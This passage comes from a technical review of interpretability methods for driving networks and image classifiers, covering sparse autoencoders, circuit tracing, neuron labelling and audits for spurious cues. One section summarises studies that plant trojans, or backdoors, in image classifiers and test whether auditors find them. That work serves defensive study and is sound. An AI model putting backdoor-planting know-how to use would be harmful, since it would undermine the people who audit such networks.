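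## Internal analyses of object detectors and driving networks

The Stanford team did not switch off any atoms in its runway network, so it could only estimate how much the predicted corners depended on them. Researchers working on driving networks and image classifiers have intervened inside their networks, and some of these interventions changed the path a simulated car would take. Only one of the networks below is an object detector. The others plan paths or classify photographs, so applying these findings to a pedestrian detector relies partly on analogy.

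### Tracing a driving network's scores

Motzkus and Bernhard's *Driving the Wrong Way*, a paper from the German automotive supplier AUMOVIO, analyses two end-to-end driving networks, GTRS and iPad. The German economics ministry funded the work through a project on safety arguments for AI functions.

Both networks take in camera images, the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left", and rate a set of candidate paths. iPad gives each path one overall score. GTRS has a separate head for each aspect of good driving, such as making progress, staying on the road, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Just before scoring, each network condenses its information about each path into a single vector, and the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors. Because the network has already mixed perception with planning by that point, an atom may stand for "a car in the way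 of this path" rather than just "a car".

The dictionary for GTRS has 256 atoms, and a quarter of them (64) can be active at once, compared with at most eight of 512 in the runway network. The assumption that only a few features are active at a time is therefore weaker for GTRS.

To find out which atoms affect which head, Motzkus and Bernhard start with a quick estimate for every atom:

influence ≈ (change in the head's score per unit of the atom's strength) × (the atom's strength − its average strength)

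This step, called attribution patching, takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the atoms. But a slope can give a wrong estimate if the score doesn't change linearly. They therefore measure the effect of the most promising atoms directly, by setting each atom to its average strength and recording how far the score moves (activation patching). Finally, they prune any link whose effect is less than a chosen fraction of the strongest effect on that head, and the remaining links form the circuit.

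If an atom's strength in a scene is 3 above its average, and a score rises by 0.02 per unit of strength, the atom's estimated influence is 0.06. If setting the atom to its average actually changes the score by 0.05, and the most influential atom changes it by 0.20, the link has 25% of the maximum effect. It would pass a 20% threshold but not a 30% one.

### A car ahead and an unused camera

One group of atoms in GTRS responds to a car in front. These atoms affect every head, including those for collisions and progress. For paths that would run into the car in front, they have a much larger effect on the collision heads, which suggests that this part of the network works as intended.

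Unexpectedly, one of the "car ahead" atoms, number 58, also influences the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front is often in a queue at a junction. They computed the circuit from the ten scenes that activated each atom most strongly, so the finding holds for scenes like those, and the influence may be weaker in others.

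This may not be a fault, since human drivers also take a queue of stationary cars as a hint that the light is red. It would be dangerous if GTRS relied on the hint so much that it missed a red light with no car in front, or followed another car through one. The researchers report no test of either situation, and their benchmark would be poorly suited to finding such failures, since GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance with the autoencoder in place. In ISO 21448 terms, atom 58 indicates a potential functional insufficiency.

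The finding about iPad is simpler and, for an assessor, probably more useful. Removing the rear camera's images changed none of the atoms, and there was no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera, so small changes to its images would not affect the output. A safety case that relied on the rear camera to detect a vehicle approaching from behind would be wrong about this network. However, an assessor could discover this without a dictionary, by blanking out the camera and checking whether the chosen path changes.

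Motzkus and Bernhard also note that separate heads make a network easier to examine, because an analyst can study what drives each score. But the heads for traffic rules give a high score when there is no sign of a violation, so the traffic-light head gives its maximum score when there is no traffic light. Methods that look for strong activations work poorly on such heads, so the researchers suggest that designers train future heads to score violations instead.

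### Switching off three atoms

The study's most striking result is an improvement in driving without any retraining. The researchers chose atom 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, along with atoms 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and scored the resulting paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives:

| Score (higher is better) | Autoencoder inserted | Three atoms switched off |
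|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision within bounds | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The original network, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall. Inserting the autoencoder therefore lowered the score by about 0.03, and switching off the three atoms raised it above the original.

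The car also became more cautious, with its progress score falling by 16%. A car that makes less progress has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Penalising the fastest paths in the original network would test whether caution alone raises its score by a similar amount. Motzkus and Bernhard don't identify what any of the three atoms responds to, so an assessor would learn that the network drives better without them but not why.

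There are also reasons to doubt that the gain would carry over to new scenes. The researchers do not state which scenes they used to choose the atoms. If these included the scoring scenes, some of the improvement may come from choosing atoms that happened to suit those scenes. They report neither a check on held-out scenes nor a comparison with switching off three other atoms.

That comparison matters because the driving score is sensitive to small disturbances. The team trained nine dictionaries that each reproduced at least 96% of the variance in GTRS's vectors. With nothing switched off, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across the nine. This spread of 0.134 is larger than the intervention's gain of 0.096, and the best of the nine scored higher than the original network even though nobody had identified a fault. The intervention did change the driving, but the evidence that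 these three atoms caused bad driving is fairly weak.

### Edited scenes and averted collisions

Gagvani and colleagues studied a smaller planner that uses one front camera. They edited images to see which atoms responded, and they also raised the strength of individual atoms and measured the braking in the planned path. If an atom becomes more active when a pedestrian appears, and raising its strength increases the planned braking, the two experiments support each other.

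The atoms' responses to the edits agreed only modestly with their effects on braking. Across edits that added a pedestrian, added a stop sign or turned a green light red, the direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit explains about 3% of the variation in braking. The comparison used the atoms that responded most to each edit, and many of them evidently do little to make the car brake.

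One reason may be that much of what the atoms represent isn't visual. The team varied the image, the route command and the car's recent motion separately. The command and the motion, alone or together, accounted for 67% of the variation in the atoms' strengths, and the remaining third depended at least partly on the image. A planner's atoms are therefore a rather indirect way to examine its perception.

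The edits are a limited test of the crosswalk example because the software that wrote the editing instructions added pedestrians only where a crosswalk was visible, to keep the images plausible. The test therefore contains the same correlation that a network might have learned from its training data, and a planner that ignored pedestrians away from crosswalks could still do well on it.

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three driving world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop and what the car should do. Their dictionary groups atoms into blocks of four because they hypothesize that it takes several directions to represent something like a car.

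They also measured how well a block matches a visible object, using about 300 labelled street images. For each of four categories (cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights), they picked the block whose response best matched the labelled area. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 when the response covers the whole object and nothing else. The average over the four was only 0.35, although roads reached 0.67. Software produced the labels, so labelling errors may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a few good pictures are weak evidence for calling a block "the car block".

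Tao and colleagues then took two scenes in which one of the networks had planned a path that led to a collision in simulation. In one, they added to a block associated with the rears of cars, and the new path avoided a box truck. In the other, they removed a block associated with roads, and the car slowed, steered differently and avoided a delivery truck. Both repairs worked with three random seeds.

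These repairs came from a search on the same two scenes, so their success is weak evidence about other scenes. The edits were also large compared with the network's original activity at that layer, about 10 times its size in the first scene and 2.5 times in the second. Edits that large show that the activity can affect the path, but they may not show what the block does in normal driving.

An assessor would want to repeat such experiments. When Tao and colleagues checked on 17 November 2026, they could not confirm that the code or trained autoencoders from the AUMOVIO study were publicly available. Gagvani's team had published its code and four autoencoders.

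### Sorting neurons by meaning

Motzkus and Bernhard interpreted their atoms largely by looking at the scenes that activated each one most, which is slow when there are thousands of atoms. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second network to do the interpretation. They mostly analyse the original neurons of the network under study, though the method can also be applied to atoms from a dictionary.

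For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, about 30 in the main experiments, and crops them to the part most relevant to the neuron. It passes the crops to a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors. The average of the crops' vectors is the neuron's position in a "semantic space". Words also have positions in this space, so an engineer can type "watermark" and find the closest neurons.

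An audit begins with two lists, one of valid concepts for the task and one of spurious ones. Each neuron gets a score for each list:

score = (highest similarity to any concept on the list) − (similarity to an empty text)

Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.28 to "curved horns", 0.21 to "palm tree" and 0.23 to the empty text. Subtracting the empty-text similarity from the other two gives a valid score of +0.05 and a spurious score of −0.02, so the neuron counts as valid for recognising an ox. A positive spurious score is a warning. If neither score is positive, the neuron is "unexpected", and a person should look at it. The method also calculates how much each neuron contributes to the output, so reviewers can begin with the influential ones.

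The method might find something in the unexpected group that nobody had suspected. In a widely used image classifier, several neurons that mattered for "ox" matched none of the labels the team had supplied. When people looked at the images, they found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen.

The team then tested these associations on generated images without an ox. A palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone rarely led the classifier to predict "ox". When all three appeared together, "ox" was among its top five predictions in more than half of the images. Testers who varied one factor at a time would probably have concluded that none mattered much.

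### The melanoma audit

Dreyer and colleagues ran their fullest audit on a network that distinguishes melanoma from other lesions in photographs of skin. They took the valid concepts from a rule dermatologists use, which covers asymmetry, ragged borders, colour, diameter and change over time. They took the spurious ones, such as rulers, plasters, hair and reddened skin, from earlier studies, so the audit tested for problems that researchers already suspected.

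It confirmed several of them. Neurons for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and a neuron for measuring scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The team tried two repairs. The first removed the 40 of the layer's 512 neurons that the team had labelled as spurious. The second retrained the network after discarding images with artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts at random onto the rest, so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

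Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, and for melanoma it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But only retraining made the network much less sensitive to artefacts added to the test images. Removing the 40 neurons left it nearly as sensitive as before, and a reddish tint still cut its accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%.

The 40 neurons were only part of the problem, presumably because other neurons carried the same information. A developer who removed the labelled neurons and declared the fault repaired would have been mistaken. The direction of the error is also odd, because the audit had found that red skin counts towards "not melanoma", so a red tint should have helped with harmless lesions. A tint over the whole photograph may affect the network differently from reddened skin, but the label "red skin" clearly didn't predict how redness would affect the classification.

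Dreyer and colleagues compare their aim to the way engineers validate an aeroplane, whose wings and wheels each have a known function. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute behind the work, gives the example of the Airbus A340-600, which has more than four million parts whose functions engineers have to understand and document.

The comparison describes the goal well, but engineers specify an aircraft part before it is made and can check it against a drawing, whereas researchers describe a neuron after training, from the images that happen to activate it. A neuron may also have several unrelated functions. The team found neurons with several functions more often in vision transformers, the type of network used for the runway study, than in an older design.

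SemanticLens also inherits the weaknesses of the second model, which for the skin network was a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. If the second model can't distinguish a faint sensor artefact from a clean image, SemanticLens will place a neuron for that artefact according to whatever else the images show. The second model may also share a spurious correlation with the first. For example, the images that most activate a neuron for crosswalk stripes might nearly all contain people, and the second model may have learned from captions that crosswalks and pedestrians go together. SemanticLens could then wrongly score the neuron as valid for finding pedestrians.

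### A unit for hands and eight aircraft features

Grounding DINO, the only object detector in this group, finds objects that a user names in words. Using *BlueGlass*, a software framework from Intel Labs, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the detector's later layers and inspected the objects that activated each atom most. One atom responded to hands and was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, including in images where the object was missing or hard to see.

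*BlueGlass* suggests that the detector sometimes takes a hand as a sign of the object a hand usually holds. This closely resembles the crosswalk detector's mistake in reverse, since here the context leads to the detection of an object that isn't there. But the evidence shows only that the hand atom and the false phone predictions occur together, and the detector might produce them by separate routes. *BlueGlass* includes a tool for altering activations, so the obvious next experiment is to switch off the hand atom and count how many of the false phone predictions disappear.

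A carmaker would also probably not use Grounding DINO unmodified. Nandigramwar and colleagues measured its average precision at 22.1 on EuroCity Persons, a set of street images for testing the detection of people, compared with 66.4 for a detector trained on those images.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the experiment that is missing for the hand atom, using a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. From a dictionary of 8,192 atoms, Sharma picked eight that seemed to show recognisable things, such as landing gear, cockpits, rows of windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each atom, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and tried two interventions.

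Blurring the patch and its neighbours changed the network's prediction in 22.0% of cases, while blurring a random region of the same image changed it in 4.5%. Switching off the atom everywhere in the image never changed the prediction. The score for the correct aircraft fell by an average of 4.5 when the patch and its neighbours were blurred, and by 0.1 when the atom was switched off.

Sharma concludes that the atoms point to parts of the image that matter, but that the network's evidence is spread over many atoms and places. The first conclusion may be a little too favourable, because a random region can fall on empty sky, while a region picked out by a landing-gear atom is nearly always on the aircraft. Blurring random parts of the aircraft would be a fairer comparison.

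The difference between the two interventions still matters for safety work, because an engineer who switched off one atom and saw no change could easily report that the network doesn't rely on landing gear. Since the evidence is spread across several related atoms, that conclusion would need a test that switches them all off at once.

### How far one finding reaches

When an intervention inside a network changes its output and suitable controls do not, the output depends on what the intervention removed. The traffic-light score's dependence on a car ahead is a reasonable example, and one well-chosen case is enough to establish it. It is far harder to show that the network has no other dependence of this kind.

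An analyst could switch off GTRS's 256 atoms one at a time in an afternoon, but this could miss failures that depend on combinations. The ox classifier went wrong when three cues appeared together, and removing any single atom barely affected the aircraft classifier. GTRS has 32,640 pairs of atoms and about 2.8 million sets of three, and Sharma's dictionary has more than 33 million pairs. Even a complete search would cover only the scenes in the data set and the patterns that the dictionary captured.

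None of these studies looked inside a lidar network or a pedestrian detector built for cars. Gagvani and colleagues say they did not explore planners that use lidar or several cameras. The only result here about how a network combines its sensors is that iPad does not use its rear camera.

How often such a reliance causes harm depends on the situations the car meets on the road. Suppose a car is first in line at 10 red lights a day, and its reliance on the car ahead makes it miss one in 10,000 of those lights. Each car would then run a red light about once in 1,000 days, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would run about one a day. Finding the circuit gives a reason to measure the failure rate at lights with no car in front, but the actual numbers have to come from driving records and tests at such lights.

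## Whether internal analysis finds flaws that nobody was looking for

When researchers find a suspicious link inside a driving network, they can't tell how many others they have overlooked. They can measure how often they find flaws by planting some. Experimenters train networks to depend on a particular cue, give them to investigators who don't know the cue, and count how often the investigators find it. If the experimenters include some sound networks, they can also count false alarms. Neither count is possible with natural flaws, because nobody has a complete list of a real network's flaws.

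Keeping a planted cue secret from the investigator matters as much as planting it, because an investigator who has heard about the cue only has to confirm it. The melanoma audit by Dreyer and colleagues, for example, started from a list of cues that earlier studies had reported.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) worked with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In one case they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so a network could recognise that class from the tag alone.

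They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. They took signal-free images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the fraction it now assigned to the planted class, called the spurious score. If adding the tag makes the network label 900 out of 1,000 such X-rays "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They counted networks that scored above 0.85 as flawed, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal as normal.

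The team tested three families of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces saliency maps. The team tried four versions.
- Concept activation (the method is called TCAV) starts from example images of a concept that the user chooses. It finds a direction for the concept in the activations of an internal layer and measures how the output changes along it.
- Training-point ranking estimates which training images had the most influence on an answer.

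All three use the network's internals in their calculations, but only TCAV measures anything about an internal representation, and the user has to name the concept first. None of them breaks activations into features or ablates anything. The study therefore tests methods closely related to internal analysis rather than internal analysis itself.

To test for a known flaw, the team gave the flawed network an image with the tag and compared the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. To test for an unknown flaw, they used images without the tag and compared the explanations from a flawed and a normal network. If the two explanations look alike, an engineer who has no tagged images gets no warning. To test for false alarms, they gave a tagged image to a normal network and checked whether the explanation highlighted the tag.

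The results for saliency maps of hand X-rays with the tag are below. A score of 1 means that two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw: flawed network's map and the ideal map (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown flaw: flawed and normal networks' maps (high is bad) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
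| False alarm: normal network's map and the ideal map (high is bad) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted a tag that the engineers knew about, but they also highlighted it in networks that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the false-alarm scores were between 0.73 and 0.81, about as high as the scores for networks that used the tag, so an engineer would learn very little from seeing it highlighted.

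The results in the middle row are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion suggests. By the team's rule of thumb, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean only weak similarity, so three of the four methods produced different maps for the two networks. But separately trained networks may differ for many reasons, and an engineer who has only the flawed network can't make the comparison. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur, even when the team knew about it.

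When the team tested for the planted signals, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms. When the planted signal was not among the listed concepts, the rankings of the other concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and normal networks.

Finally, the team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One randomly chosen group heard beforehand about possible spurious signals, and the other did not. These are the median ratings for a flawed network:

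| Explanation shown | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

No method led people to reject the flawed network if they had not been told about the flaw. Even among people who had been told, only those using TCAV rejected it. The explanations made uninformed people a little warier, but their median rating only fell from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale. Those who saw influential training images also gave a 3 to a sound network.

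### Comparing a network with normal ones

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) included a method that examines internal layers using caricatures. A caricature is a computer-generated image that excites a chosen layer in the same way as a given photograph, so it roughly shows what that layer picks up. They used 12 normal image classifiers and 24 abnormal ones, and counted an abnormal network as detected if its visualisations stood out more than those of any normal network.

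Ten of the 24 networks had unusual training that mostly hurt their ordinary test scores, and the caricatures exposed all ten. The other 14 had subtler faults, and the caricatures exposed seven of them. The seven were the six networks with a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that produces a wrong answer, and one of the four that had learned to read a class number printed in the corner of the image. The caricatures missed the other three of those four, the three networks trained without one of the classes, and the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

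Integrated Gradients, a saliency method, had nearly the opposite results, exposing all four networks that read the printed number but only one of the six with a backdoor. An auditor would have to know what kind of flaw to look for to choose the better tool.

The detection rule also implies a false-alarm rate of about 8%, because a thirteenth normal network would have roughly a one-in-13 chance of standing out more than the other twelve.

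The larger problem for finding unknown hazards is that the reference networks may have the same flaw as the detector under audit. If nearly all pedestrians in a carmaker's street images are on crosswalks, twelve reference networks trained on those images would probably all rely on the stripes to detect pedestrians, and a detector that did the same would look normal.

### Trojans in an image classifier

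Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans (backdoors) in one network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley emoji, four to a visual style, such as an image redrawn in the texture of jellybeans, and four to an everyday object. One of the object trojans made the network label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The object trojans most resemble natural spurious correlations. They worked on 31% to 43% of images, compared with at least 82% for the patch and style trojans.

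The team first tested 16 saliency methods on images containing the trigger patch, an advantage no real auditor would have. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

Nine other tools needed no such images. They generate or assemble pictures that push the network towards a particular wrong answer, in the hope that they will resemble the trigger. The team asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options after seeing these pictures. Each tool's pictures went to 100 people, and another 100 saw pictures from all nine tools. With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of the answers came from real recognition. The best tools came mostly from research on fooling networks. No tool helped people find the style trojans.

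Two of the nine tools made pictures from neurons inside the network, and these pictures did worse than those made from the output neuron alone. Casper and colleagues suggest that groups of neurons, rather than single ones, recognise a trigger, and that many inner neurons play little part in recognising it. This is evidence against studying neurons one at a time, but weaker evidence against sparse dictionaries, which researchers developed to deal with this problem.

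The benchmark made the tools' task easier by including the right answer among the options people saw and by specifying which wrong class to investigate. Training also tends to make a trojan a particularly strong association, so natural flaws may be harder to find.

The organisers of a later competition dropped the multiple-choice format and asked entrants to guess, by any method, the secret triggers of four more object trojans in the network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries identified all four triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two more entries found three and the last found one, according to the results on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page.

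TextCAVs, one of the two perfect entries, worked with internal activations. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activation space, without any example images, and measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. The words came from a long list supplied by a language model. This avoids much of the problem that Adebayo's team had with TCAV, because nobody has to suspect carrots in particular. However, the method can find a cue only if a word names it and that word is on the list.

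Both perfect entries also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for concepts that mattered to the trojaned network but not to the clean one. The entrants knew that there were four triggers and that each was a common object. An auditor of a pedestrian detector would have no clean network for comparison and would not know how many flaws there were or what kind.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a much larger programme from 2020, a competition to detect trojans in networks that its test teams had prepared. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights. It is fast and works best on small networks when there are reference networks to compare, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion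 works backwards from a wrong answer to the input that causes it. Here too, searching for inputs that cause the bad behaviour arguably worked better than inspecting the internals directly.

### Reading circuits from a vision transformer

Most of the methods in these tests are older than sparse dictionaries. The most ambitious recent attempt to find spurious correlations with a dictionary is *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* by Chen, Li and Peng (2026). It studies vision transformers, the type of network the runway detector uses.

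A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer. Chen and colleagues instead train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the network's computation. It takes the numbers that enter a processing block in each layer, turns them into a few active features, and uses those features to predict the output of that block and of later ones. After training, its weights are fixed, so the strength of the link from feature s to feature t can be read from them without running any images:

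w = (sum of the vectors that s writes to the layers between s and t) · (the vector that t reads with)

Many pairs of features have a large w but are hardly ever active together, so the link has little effect in practice. The team therefore multiplies w by the share of cases where both features are active.

To check that these links matter, they picked 50 classes of photograph at random. For each class they averaged out the ten features with the strongest links and measured the accuracy:

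| Network | Unaltered | Ten random features averaged out | Ten strongest features averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Transformer trained on labelled photographs | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The drop in CLIP's accuracy to 0.22 is large. Oddly, averaging out random features improved CLIP by six points, which suggests that differences of that size mean little, but the drop is far bigger. Using w alone, without the correction, reduced accuracy only to 0.48. The experiment shows that the method can find features the network uses, but not which of them are spurious.

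To find flaws that nobody was looking for, Chen and colleagues search for features that are strongly linked to a class but seldom active in pictures of it. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Nobody had to label the pictures or suggest a cue, but a person still had to look at the features to identify them.

They show this search for two classes and note that the results agree with earlier research on the same data. They did not score it on planted flaws hidden from the people searching, and they give no count of the spurious features it missed or the harmless ones it flagged. Other recent work has a similar gap. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the experimenters knew what to look for, because they put a coloured square on photographs of dogs and checked whether their method highlighted it.

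The definition would also wrongly label the crosswalk detector's stripe feature causal. Nearly all the pedestrians in the detector's images are on crosswalks, so the feature would have a strong link to "pedestrian" and would be active in most pictures of pedestrians. Chen and colleagues label such features causal. They drew their pictures from three collections to reduce the problem. This works only if some of the pictures show pedestrians away from crosswalks, and a developer who had enough of those could simply test the detector on them.

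The team's other main result concerns removing a flaw. Waterbirds is a collection of pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. A classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of the water birds shown on land. The team found the features that belonged to the circuit for one background but not the other, and averaged them out. Accuracy on those birds rose to 71%, compared with 60% for the best rival method, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The choice of features mattered, since removing the same number of random active features instead cut accuracy on the water birds to 22%.

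This is a good repair with a proper control, but the team had sorted the pictures by background beforehand, so the method did not have to locate the flaw.

### Cues that people can't see

Nearly every tool above failed on blur and style, and cameras leave traces that are even harder to notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the marks that JPEG compression, sharpening and particular camera models leave in the pixels. These traces can predict what a picture shows. For instance, in one huge collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

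To test whether networks learn such shortcuts, the team planted one by assigning one of 22 compression settings to each class of photograph and varying how often the images of a class received its setting. The stronger this link, the more an image's compression interfered with the network's recognition of its content. Networks trained with a strong link also became better at identifying the make of camera that had taken a picture, although the team had manipulated only the compression. Their accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same scheme as the training images, so a developer who took the training and test images from the same source would have seen an improvement.

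Similarly, if most of a car company's night-time images came from one camera model, the network might learn to treat that camera's traces as a sign of darkness, and switching camera suppliers would then change its behaviour. An analyst would struggle to find this with a dictionary, because the images that most activated the atom would have nothing visible in common. Stojnić's team measured such traces with probes, which required knowing each image's camera or compression setting.

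They also found a partial remedy. Randomly changing the colours of training images, blurring some and turning some grey made a network much less sensitive to the traces left by both image processing and cameras. A developer can do this without knowing which trace the network would otherwise have used.

### Looking for flaws from outside

The crosswalk detector now has a real counterpart, which researchers found without examining the network's internals. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

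Their agent is a program built around a language model. It proposes a cue that a network might depend on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and reads the network's scores. It then makes new images with and without the cue. If the scores don't separate as expected, it revises the idea and tries again, up to ten times.

The finding about YOLOv8 rests on detection scores for artificial images. In these images, pedestrians away from crosswalks may differ in other ways, such as how far away they stand, and a lower score does not necessarily mean that the detector missed a pedestrian. Li and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether the reliance is harmful. But an engineer who read their result would know what to test next, and internal analysis is supposed to provide that guidance. No intervention has yet confirmed the hand atom that Nandigramwar and colleagues found inside an object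 detector.

The team also ran the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives higher scores to birds on beaches. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those from three simpler methods. Ten further models each depended on two cues. The agent identified both cues in four out of five models that required them together, but in only one out of five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Li and colleagues also note that the language model's preconceptions limit the hypotheses it generates, and the agent did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations.

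This benchmark can't show whether internal analysis would have worked better. Each model is an ordinary detector plus a second program that lowers the detector's score when the cue is absent, so the flaw lies outside the detector's network. The benchmark also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because all 130 models have a planted dependency.

An older approach uses software that groups similar test images and looks for groups in which the network makes unusually many mistakes. If the software put the crosswalk detector's few test images without stripes in one group, that group would contain all the misses and the flaw would be obvious.

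Researchers have tested subgroup search on planted flaws far more thoroughly than they have tested internal analysis. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a public benchmark with 886 set-ups, 520 of which involve a misleading correlation. Planting a flaw doesn't always work, and in some cases the network did better on the supposedly weak group than it did overall. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) used 100 set-ups with one to three planted weaknesses each, and found that the search methods tend to merge several weaknesses into one.

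Subgroup search needs labelled images on which the network fails. If the test set had no pedestrians away from crosswalks, the search would have no mistakes to group. Internal analysis could in principle still find the stripe feature, which is its clearest potential advantage. Subgroup search also doesn't explain the failures it finds, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. Their method shows where in the image a shortcut lies, but the user has to name the suspected attribute first.

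*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only a box around the object, not a guess about which cue is spurious. The test removes one patch of the image at a time and records how much the network's confidence falls. It then divides the largest fall from a patch outside the box by the largest fall from a patch inside. If these are 0.15 and 0.10, the ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 suggests a spurious cue. Road images usually come with such boxes, so a similar test might catch a reliance on crosswalk stripes. It could also miss one, because removing a single patch leaves the rest of the crosswalk visible. The test would miss a camera trace inside the box.

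### Detection rates, false alarms and road perception

The best result against hidden flaws came from two entries in the 2024 competition, which found all four triggers. But a method that finds only 47% of such triggers would have a 5% chance of finding all four. The entrants also had a clean network to compare with and knew how many triggers there were. For subtle faults of several kinds, the caricatures have the best score, seven out of 14, with an implied false-alarm rate of about 8%, but that method requires a dozen normal networks. None of these studies measured the detection rate or false-alarm rate of sparse dictionaries or concept circuits in a blind test.

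If the aim is to find hazards, a method could be useful even if most of the features it flags are harmless. Suppose a dictionary has 6,144 features, like the one for CLIP, and five of them reflect real flaws. A method that catches three of the five and flags 1% of the harmless features would flag 64 in total. Engineers could check each one by editing test images, and finding three real flaws would be worth that work. A method that flagged 30% of the harmless features would give them more than 1,800 to check.

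These rates come almost entirely from networks that give one label to a whole photograph. A road detector has to find many objects in one image, and its most dangerous mistake is to miss one. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that work for one kind of AI often fail for another, and that the teams in their programme had to do significant work to adapt. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that even the benchmarks for subgroup search mainly cover whole-image classification. *VISLIX* (2025) adds that methods built for classifiers suit object detection poorly because detection depends on both the object and its surroundings.

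A direct test for road perception would not be hard to design. Experimenters could train twenty pedestrian detectors, plant a different cue in each of ten, and give all twenty to two teams, one that can inspect the detectors' internals and one that can only run them. If the cues were ones people would be unlikely to test for, such as a kerb texture or a camera trace, comparing the teams' results would show whether access to the internals helps find them.

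## Whether an internal analysis is faithful, stable and complete

Without blind-test results for sparse dictionaries, an assessor can still check whether the method gives an internal analysis that is faithful, stable and complete. A laboratory checks a new pressure gauge for similar properties. The gauge should respond to pressure and not to temperature (faithfulness), give the same reading as a second gauge of the same make (stability), and cover the pressures that matter (completeness).

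### Faithfulness

An explanation can predict a network's output and still describe the wrong mechanism. If an engineer proposes that the crosswalk detector finds people by their legs, every test image of a person on a crosswalk will fit the proposal even if the detector actually relies on the stripes, because both are in view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls agreement with the network's outputs behavioural faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. An assessor needs explanatory faithfulness because the network's intermediate steps determine what the detector does on a street without stripes.

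Researchers usually estimate faithfulness by ablation. They keep the features in the proposed circuit, average out all the others, and calculate

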